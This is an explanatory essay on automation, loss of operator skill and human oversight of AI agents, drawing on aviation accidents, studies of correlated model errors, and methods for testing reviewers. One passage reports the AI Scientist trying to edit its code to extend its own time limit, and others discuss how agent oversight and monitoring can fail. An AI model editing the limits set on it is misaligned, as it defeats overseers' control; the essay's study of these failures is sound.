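Drivers who look up from a phone can be slow to respond because they weren't watching the road. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether people also lose track when they are following the task but a machine makes the decisions. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, received advice, or left the decision entirely to the program.

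When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had worked under full automation had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. If so, a clearer display would help less than letting the operator make some of the decisions.

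Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by how much of the work the machine did, from collecting and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it was also associated with worse situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once the machine chose the action as well as analysing information.

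Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in realistic nuclear plant work and did not find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report on licensed operators who worked through scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. They argue that results from simplified laboratory tasks are a poor guide to designing automation for professionals. That is plausible, because a control-room crew can fall back on colleagues, procedures and years of training that a student in a laboratory lacks.

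Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argued that the nuclear study was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable form of automation, lacked a measure of routine performance and assessed situation awareness badly. It may also have had too few participants to detect the effect, and the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. Some of these objections are serious, since a study can't rule out a trade-off if it measures only one side of it. But they don't add to the positive evidence, which comes mostly from simplified tasks. A plant's own crews will have to be tested to find out whether they lose track of what is happening under heavy automation.

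Generative AI use is even less like the original experiments. According to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026), researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators with well-defined tasks. Generative AI gathers information, analyses it, chooses an answer and produces the result, on any subject and for people with no training. Researchers don't yet know whether the effect is larger, smaller or different under these conditions.

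Experiments on this trade-off usually switch off the automation but leave the displays working. Similarly, drivers in simulator studies have a clear view of the road when they look up. In a real failure, the operator may lose the automation and the displays at the same time.

### When one fault takes both the automation and a tool

In an invented plant, a sensor fails once every 10,000 hours and takes an hour to repair. The automation can't run without it, so each failure triggers a handover to the operator. All other causes together trigger handovers equally often. Over a million hours, the sensor is out of service for about 100 hours, and about 100 of the roughly 200 handovers happen because it failed.

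| | Total | With the sensor missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Handovers triggered by the sensor | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Handovers from other causes | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| All handovers | 200 | 100.01 | 50% |

The sensor works 99.99% of the time, yet it is missing in half of the handovers. Its reliability hardly matters to this result. If both the sensor and the other causes of handover became ten times rarer, the share would still be about half. What matters is how often the sensor triggers a handover compared with everything else:

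share of handovers without the sensor ≈ s / (s + o)

Here s is the rate of handovers triggered by the sensor and o is the rate from other causes. If other causes were ten times as common as sensor failures, the share would fall to 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose the operator handles 95% of handovers successfully with the sensor and 60% without it. If the sensor is unavailable for 100 out of 200 handovers, 45 handovers would fail, 40 of them without the sensor. An engineer who assumed that the sensor would almost always be available would expect about 10 failures.

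A second sensor could solve most of this problem if it failed independently of the first. With a backup that is unavailable 1% of the time, the expected number of failed handovers drops back to about 10. If whatever disables the main sensor also disables the backup half the time, the expected number is still about 27. Ice, a power cut or a software update can easily affect two sensors of the same make.

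The other remedy is automation that can operate for a while without the sensor. If the sensor fails, the operator gets a warning and a limited time to take over, instead of an immediate handover. The automation must be able to detect the failure and continue safely without it.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and at the edge of a cloud layer. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the next four and a half minutes in its 2012 final report.

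| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect; one co-pilot takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 60 s | All three airspeed displays agree |
| 97 s | The captain returns |
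| 263 s | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the sea |

The blocked probes left the pilots without reliable airspeed readings. The computers needed those readings to run the autopilot and the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling whatever the pilot does with the stick, so the pilots lost both at the same time.

When the automation disconnected, the pilots also had to deal with two things it had hidden. It had been countering turbulence, and within two seconds the aircraft banked more than eight degrees to the right without anyone touching the stick. It had also just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, and the thrust stayed locked at that setting. The engines were at 84%, but level flight required 95%.

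The co-pilot immediately announced that he had the controls, as pilots learn to do, and began correcting the bank. But he also pulled the nose up abruptly, from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. BEA considers his surprise normal for any crew, but his inputs too large for high altitude, where neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand.

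Both co-pilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings within seconds, but neither called for the procedure for it, which sets a nose angle and thrust that are safe even when the speed is unknown. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but no message on the displays stated this. The messages listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and replaced one another quickly. One gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the danger. In the simulator a few months earlier, the crew had practised losing airspeed readings without any such messages, so the real event did not resemble the exercise.

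The crew still had independent evidence. The non-flying co-pilot saw from the other instruments that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. BEA considers these instructions imprecise but sufficient in the short term, and the flying pilot did lower the nose for a while. The non-flying co-pilot then resumed looking for the fault. With no way of knowing which data source to trust, he switched his colleague's display to a different one just as the original was about to recover, which prolonged the loss of airspeed on that side.

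About a minute after the handover began, the missing tool was back and all three speed readings matched. By then the crew had stopped trusting their instruments, and the aircraft was entering a stall. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. They had already heard two brief stall warnings that may have seemed false, and another alert had been sounding almost continuously. The flying pilot may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of too much speed. The guidance bars on his display had also disappeared and returned on their own, and at times they indicated that he should raise the nose.

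The stall then disabled the warning, because at measured speeds below 60 knots the system ignored readings of the angle at which air met the wing, and it could not sound the alarm without them. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling up, and the alarm stopped. A crew that judged its actions by the alarm would have wrongly concluded that it should pull up.

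The captain's return was a second handover, and it went no better than the first. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control, did not understand the situation and had tried everything. This described their situation but left out their recent actions, the cause and the instruments that still worked. BEA thinks he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, but the urgency prevented this. The co-pilots had been able to give an orderly account earlier, when they understood the situation. The briefing before the captain's rest had covered the turbulence, the clouds and the radio contacts reasonably well, though he left no instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead.

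Losing the airspeed readings did not make the accident inevitable. Other crews had lost theirs at cruising altitude and had generally also failed to apply the procedure, but their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. These outcomes had reassured the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities that the procedure was an adequate safeguard, even though crews were getting through without it.

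BEA concludes that the safety model assumed a crew would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. These steps were supposed to back one another up, but on flight 447 the failure to steady the aircraft made the diagnosis harder, and without a diagnosis the crew could not find the procedure. More hand-flying practice might have helped the co-pilot hold the aircraft steady, and a message naming the airspeed fault might have led the crew to the procedure, so it is hard to attribute the accident to lost skill or lost tools alone.

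### Qantas 72

Eight months earlier, the crew of another A330 regained control after a fault in the same kind of data. Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began occasionally sending wildly wrong values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), describes how the autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of mostly false warnings.

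Two minutes later, while the pilots were still assessing the situation, the flight computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The pilots brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet, but less than three minutes after the first dive the computers commanded a second, milder one.

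If one of the two values the computers normally averaged suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against single errors. But when a second wrong value arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers treated it as valid. The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had affected the flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and its sister model.

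The crew was much better equipped to diagnose the problem than the crew of flight 447. Two of the three data units worked normally throughout. According to Code7700, a website for pilots that quotes the full investigation report, the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. The crew could therefore see which source disagreed with the others. They also had a fault message that identified unit 1, although the unit was still marking its false air data as valid.

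Even so, the pilots could not be sure they had removed the cause, especially after the second dive. They treated further dives as possible, declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

The two flights illustrate the difference between losing one source out of three and losing all three together. A crew can find a single faulty source by comparing it with the others, which it can keep using. The comparison between the flights is limited, however, because the Qantas flight was in daylight and its dives ended within seconds, whereas the Air France aircraft needed correct handling from the start. Different crews might also have coped differently with either fault.

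A week after the Qantas accident, Airbus issued a procedure that let crews stop relying on a misbehaving unit without first working out why it was misbehaving. According to ATSB's *Safety issue*, crews who saw the relevant fault message were to switch off the air data part of the unit it named, then deal with the rest of that unit. This could not have worked on flight 447, because for the first half minute there was no good airspeed source to switch to.

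## Checking AI agents with software and other AI models

The Qantas crew could tell which air data unit was wrong because two other units worked independently of it. People who oversee AI agents rarely have such independent evidence. The agent itself writes much of what they use to check it, and a second AI model used as a check may make the same mistake.

Agents also choose how to do the job. An autopilot holds the altitude the crew selects. An agent receives a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps, carries them out with other software and changes its approach when a step fails. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call this delegating discretion as well as action. The overseer has to judge both the result and how the agent reached it.

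### What there is to review

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers download their old invoices. The agent proposes a plan, so the developer can correct a bad approach before work starts. It then makes *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to search files, run commands or install something. A log records these calls. Before a risky step, such as deleting a file, the agent may stop and ask for approval. At the end it delivers the changed code, tests that run the code on sample inputs, and a summary.

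If the agent has misunderstood the task and lets any customer download any invoice, its plan, code and test may not reveal the error. The plan may mention only a download page, and the test may confirm only that a logged-in customer receives an invoice. All three are consistent because they share the same misunderstanding. A developer can get independent evidence by writing a separate test in which one customer requests another's invoice.

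For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task, drafted plans with the agent, occasionally watched it work and reviewed the result. Many put effort into planning to reduce later repairs. They also split the work into small pieces, which may be why they seldom watched the agent work.

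Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reviewing the finished code was slow because the developers hadn't written it. One spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also required another full review because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

### Shortcuts in place of reading the code

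Many of the developers relied on the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. This fails when an agent departs from its plan. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Passing tests does not prove that code is correct. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote programs to one specification. Of these programs, 48 passed all 200 randomly chosen tests, but 21 of the 48 failed at least once on a million further inputs. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests.

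The developers also skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. They trusted the agent most with subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. They seem reasonable for a throwaway prototype. One developer instead approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews can't show how many errors either approach missed, and the tasks were small, so longer runs may be harder to oversee.

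### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Reading everything an agent did can be impractical even for a simple question. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the log, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

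Auditing an agent's steps can still find errors even when its answer is correct. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that was testing agents on its own routine work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across flies. Its answer was within the accepted margin, but when the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the same method could give a wrong answer with a different fly.

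Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so the overseer needs cues that are quick to read. For a task about leg movements, the lab's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. This check requires knowledge of flies rather than of the agent, but it misses small errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. An agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look right.

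Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The lab's researchers disagreed about how much to specify. Sparse instructions left the agent to fill in the method with its own assumptions, whereas very detailed ones supplied part of the solution the agent was supposed to find. Limits work only if the agent can't change them. In tests of the AI Scientist, a research system Sakana AI introduced in 2024, some experiments ran over their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

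### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps in their argument have much better support than others.

The case for automated checks begins with *approval fatigue*, in which someone who receives many permission requests, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without reading. Mitchell and colleagues support this mainly with users' own accounts and developers' documents, not with counts of harmful requests that people approved. Research on alarms comes closer to measuring the problem. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and report that 83% are false, according to *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*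 (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). In hospitals, frequent false alarms have measurably slowed the response to real ones. Approval requests probably have a similar effect.

The next step in the argument is that people who rely on AI lose skill and critical judgement. The evidence from colonoscopy and programming is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person can catch. In most of this research, people used AI to help with a task. Overseeing an agent that does the whole task might be worse for their skill because they get even less practice, or better because careful review is a form of practice.

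The developers' shortcuts don't show a loss of skill either, although Mitchell and colleagues cite them as evidence that oversight is weakening. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer only once. The developers attributed their shortcuts largely to the volume of code and the need to move fast, which might well lead a developer whose skill was intact to do the same.

The last step is a feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write smooth, reassuring summaries, making the next approval even less careful. The loop is plausible because people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have no data on the whole cycle.

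Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that the effects may be modest and people may adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong one. The third is that people won't need to oversee agents that reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has shown that such agents are achievable, and that regulations require oversight now.

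This last reply doesn't address a weaker version of the objection. If agents improve faster than their overseers decline, fewer errors may get through overall, even though people catch a smaller share of those that remain. The strongest checker in Gan and Gan's simulation had this effect.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Having another model review an agent's work costs little, and it can catch errors that the two models don't share. Researchers can estimate how many errors models share by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

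*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

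Suppose a reviewer uses a second model to check an agent, and each gets 100 of 1,000 four-choice questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about three wrong answers, or 0.4% of their shared answers. Suppose instead that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They would then agree on 30 wrong answers, or 3.4% of their shared answers. That is still lower than the agent's own error rate of 10%, but about eight times what it would be if the errors were independent.

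Models' confidence may not help to identify wrong answers that they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in their shared wrong answers, though the sample had only 46 questions.

Some wrong answers are tempting, and any model may choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking which wrong answers other models chose on the same questions. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. They measured the similarity of each pair by how much the two models' texts had in common when a compression program processed them together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing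 models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

These results help people choose a reviewer, but they understate the risk of relying on one, because the reviewer will miss an error that every model tends to make, regardless of why they all make it.

It is unclear whether better models will give more independent opinions. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in programs written by 12 models, with the stronger models failing in more distinctive ways. But Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests more often than their overall failure rates would predict.

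A majority vote among several programs helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would allow. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain.

Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which at least two of their 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one very bad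 program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Knight and Leveson found the same problem among human programmers in 1986, when 27 people wrote programs to this specification.

A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

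Disagreement between agents is often more useful to an overseer than agreement. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. If two agents interpret the phrase "their old invoices" differently, the developer knows to settle its meaning before any code is written.

### When the AI service is unavailable

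If an agent and its AI reviewer run on the same provider's service, one outage stops both, and the developer is left with half-finished code and no assistant to explain it. Often this only delays the work. But if the agent was in the middle of repairing a live payment system, the developer has to work out right away what it has already changed, and that requires a log that is available without the AI service.

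The average harm from an outage may be misleading if people lose help when they are busiest. Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine technician who oversees the security of nearly a thousand networked devices, along with other duties. The technician can refer a suspicious alert to experts on shore only when the submarine can communicate. In a congested passage under radio silence, the workload is high and the experts are out of reach. Conklin and colleagues propose software that estimates the technician's workload from the ship's own data and lets the AI handle more of the minor alerts when the workload is high. They have not yet tested this. The software would also make the technician depend most on the AI when nobody else could check it.

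### A proof that nobody has read

Some checking tools don't rely on a language model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read in full, but it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

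They could do this because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic, regardless of how Claude arrived at it or how convincing it looks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which work statistically, with the proof checker, which follows rules literally. A model and a checker are therefore unlikely to share an error the way two language models might.

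The kernel could still contain a bug, so the communities also used checkers written by different people in other programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an export that contained no executable code, in case the original files were malicious. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a computer with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. An outage at an AI company would not have affected that check.

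Bainbridge worried that an operator cannot check decisions that a computer makes better and faster than a person. A proof checker is an exception, since it lets people know that a result is right even if they can't follow how the AI reached it. But the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands the AI's proof yet, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't understand all of it either. Mathematicians will need that understanding to explain the proof's ideas and use them elsewhere.

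A proof checker also can't determine whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. For example, someone might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the requirement doesn't say that the output must contain the same items as the input. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists this problem among the things Lean's kernel does not cover, along with extra axioms and unfinished steps, both of which software can detect.

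Mathematicians had settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added it to Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have substituted something easier. People still had to judge whether Mathlib's version expresses what Riemann meant, but that version is only a few lines plus the definitions behind them, all of which specialists can read.

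Most work that people give to agents has no precise statement of what counts as correct. A developer could try to prove that an invoice page never shows a customer somebody else's invoices, but would first have to define which invoices belong to which customer. If a company has three employees with separate accounts, for example, someone has to decide whether each may download the others' invoices.

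## Keeping and testing the ability to take over

A company can define exactly which invoices each customer may see and still not know whether its developers would notice a leak while their AI reviewer was down. To find out, it has to remove the reviewer and count the leaks the developers catch. It can't infer this from their results with the reviewer running or from a policy that names them as the fallback.

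Gan and Gan describe a procedure for doing this. Nobody has validated it as a whole, but its parts are standard in signal detection research.

### A test with one tool missing

The company first chooses one kind of error, such as a change that shows one customer's data to another, and decides how often reviewers must catch it without the tool. Suppose it wants 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewers then need a sensitivity of:

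d' = z(90%) − z(5%) = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926

That value squared is 8.56. In Gan and Gan's running example, people without special training have a d'² of 0.25, so the other 8.31 must come from trained skill. The reviewers with the middle checker have 2.46, which is enough to find half of the errors but less than a third of what the 90% target requires.

Next, the company withdraws the tool, along with anything that would fail with it, and chooses test cases that match the likely reason for a failure. A power cut at the checker's data centre wouldn't change the reviewers' work, so they can be tested on ordinary code changes. But if the checker fails because the company has moved to a software design the checker can't analyse, the design will be unfamiliar to the reviewers too, and a test on the old code would overstate how well they could take over.

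The reviewers must not have seen the test cases before, and somebody else must have established which ones are faulty. Real errors are often too rare for this, so testers plant errors in work they have already verified. Software engineers have used planted faults since the 1970s. Gan and Gan suggest testing people who check AI-written research by planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or data that leaks from a model's training set into its test set. The score measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that testers thought to plant.

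Reviewers will probably flag more cases in a test than at work because they expect to find faults, so testers have to count false alarms as well as the faults reviewers catch. They should also time the decisions, because reviewers need to catch a faulty change before it goes live.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors, which it calls canaries, in an agent's everyday output, because an announced test can't measure how well people pay attention during routine work. A reviewer who misses one may need a break, a different task or retraining. Someone has to remove the missed errors before they do any harm.

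The same cases can be used to score the checker alone, which helps reveal a silent failure or reviewers who defer to the tool. If reviewers and the checker together achieve a higher d'² than the sum of their separate values, skilled people probably benefit more from the checker than unskilled people do. A better checker might then make skill more valuable, contrary to Gan and Gan's main result.

A later test shows how fast the skill fades. Suppose reviewers do no unaided work for four periods and their trained skill falls from 2.46 to 1.28. They have kept about 52% of it, or 85% per period, since 0.85⁴ is 0.52. When testers compare many reviewers, those who were lucky in the first test will usually do worse in the second even if they have forgotten nothing, so skill seems to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct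 for luck in the other. The company also needs records of how much unaided work each person did, because job titles don't show that.

Finally, the company records how long it would take to repair the checker, bring in outside experts or train new reviewers. The time that past trainees needed to become competent is a cautious estimate of the training lag in the reserve rule. A rehearsal should cover that whole interval and include everyone whose judgement a decision needs. Counting only the reviewers can mislead. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%.

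### What a test of this size can show

Suppose the test has 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, and the reviewers flag 50 of the faulty ones and 5 of the sound ones. Their measured d' is 1.645, with a standard error of about 0.25. The true value could easily be between 1.16 and 2.13, which corresponds to catching between 32% and 68% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because there were only five false alarms. With three, the measured d' would be 1.88, and with seven it would be 1.48. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

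Even the smaller test would show that these reviewers are far below the 2.93 they need to catch 90% of errors, but it would not detect a slow decline in their skill. Without practice they lose 0.37 units of d'² in one period, while the standard error of d'² is about 0.8. They could lose about three-quarters of their trained skill before the difference between two tests of this size clearly exceeded chance.

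Larger or more frequent tests would help, but reviewers' time is expensive. At ten minutes a case, one person would need more than 33 hours for 200 cases. Many organisations would have to pool a team's results, and would then not know which members could still do the job.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the reviewers have independent evidence of every fault. A reviewer and an AI model may rely on the same outdated list of which accounts belong to which customer. After the model is withdrawn, the reviewer still relies on that list and would wrongly approve the same change as the model. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the reviewers could repair the faults they find.

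Between tests, an organisation could watch for warning signs that are easier to monitor, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who disagree with an agent less and less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking both, and also whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since reviews can also get shorter because people have become better at them, and disagreement can fall because the agent has improved. Tracking them is also a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers start to reward long reviews, reviewers can make theirs look longer by leaving the window open.

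### Ways to keep the skill

The most direct way to keep a skill is to keep using it. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann later found a similar result, though neither study assigned practice at random. However, each case done by hand takes longer than it would with the automation, and the practice may exercise the wrong skill. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day practises steering, but the pilots in Casner's experiment had more trouble with diagnosis.

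Simulators let people practise handling faults they may never meet at work. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), in which medical trainees learned specific skills better through simulation with deliberate practice than through traditional clinical training. This is evidence that simulation helps people acquire skills, but not that it helps them keep those skills through years of supervising a machine. Exercises can also be unrealistically orderly, as the airspeed exercise was for the crew of Air France 447.

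Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends it but gives no measured effect. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Japan offer indirect evidence, because their doctors were in effect rotating between assisted and unassisted work. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan, so regular unaided work evidently does not guarantee stable detection. It may matter whether doctors find out what they missed, but neither study was designed to test that.

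Reviewers can also write down their own judgement before they see the tool's, which prevents the tool's answer from anchoring theirs. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice. The experiment tested decisions made with AI advice, so it doesn't show that cognitive forcing preserves people's ability to work without it.

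Recording an unaided first judgement takes extra time on every case, and there is early evidence that people like a system less when it makes them rely on it less. But if the organisation later learns which cases were faulty, it can use the recorded judgements as a continuous test of unaided performance on real work.

A less strict version lets people choose whether to see the AI's answer. They can still work alone, but those who are busy or unsure will probably look every time. In Krakauer's model, these people then lose the most practice.

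Designers can also build tools whose workings users can follow. The best measurement of their effect comes from the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students who used an AI tutor did not show the lower exam scores that went with unrestricted help, although that drop was itself uncertain. This evidence, too, covers only a short period of learning. Attaching an explanation to every output is a weaker remedy because a busy reviewer can skip it.

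An expert who is exhausted, or whose bonus depends on approvals, may miss as many errors as a novice, so some measures protect attention or motivation instead of skill. Organisations can enforce breaks, split long shifts among several people, stop rewarding overseers for how many outputs they approve, and make sure they don't benefit when the AI's output is accepted.

These methods cannot yet be ranked, because nobody has compared them over years in people who supervise automation. Gan and Gan outline a trial that would begin to do so. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and a random subset of teams would also get extra training. If scores without the tool fell only in teams that lacked the training, the organisation would know how much the training helped. If scores stayed level in all teams, it could save the money it would have spent on training.

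### Doing without a human fallback

Keeping people in practice is sometimes an expensive way to prepare for a failure, and a backup tool may reduce the skill they need. If a backup with a d'² of 2.25 keeps working when the main checker fails, reviewers need only 0.21 units of trained skill to find half of the errors, instead of 2.46. For the 90% target, they need 6.06 instead of 8.31. These reductions depend on the backup being independent of both the reviewers and whatever disabled the main checker.

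Accepting more false alarms also reduces the skill that people need. If the middle checker has just failed, its reviewers might face 1,000 software changes, ten of them faulty. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they catch five of the ten and wrongly hold back about 50 sound changes. At 20%, they catch about eight and wrongly hold back about 200. The 90% target then requires 4.26 units of skill, roughly half as much as before. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to the 200 changes. If the reviewers have to clear them the same afternoon, they may not have time to review anything properly.

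A stricter option is to delay every case until the checker works again. This suits a new invoice page, which customers can wait for, but not an urgent security repair, because attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Outside experts can shorten the wait if they are available, which the company should test by calling them during a rehearsal.

Bainbridge makes an exception for systems that are simple and cheap to shut down, because an automatic safe stop needs no skill from the operator at the moment of failure. But a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Stopping can also require the equipment that has failed, since a car needs to sense the road to pull over. A silent failure may not trigger the stop.

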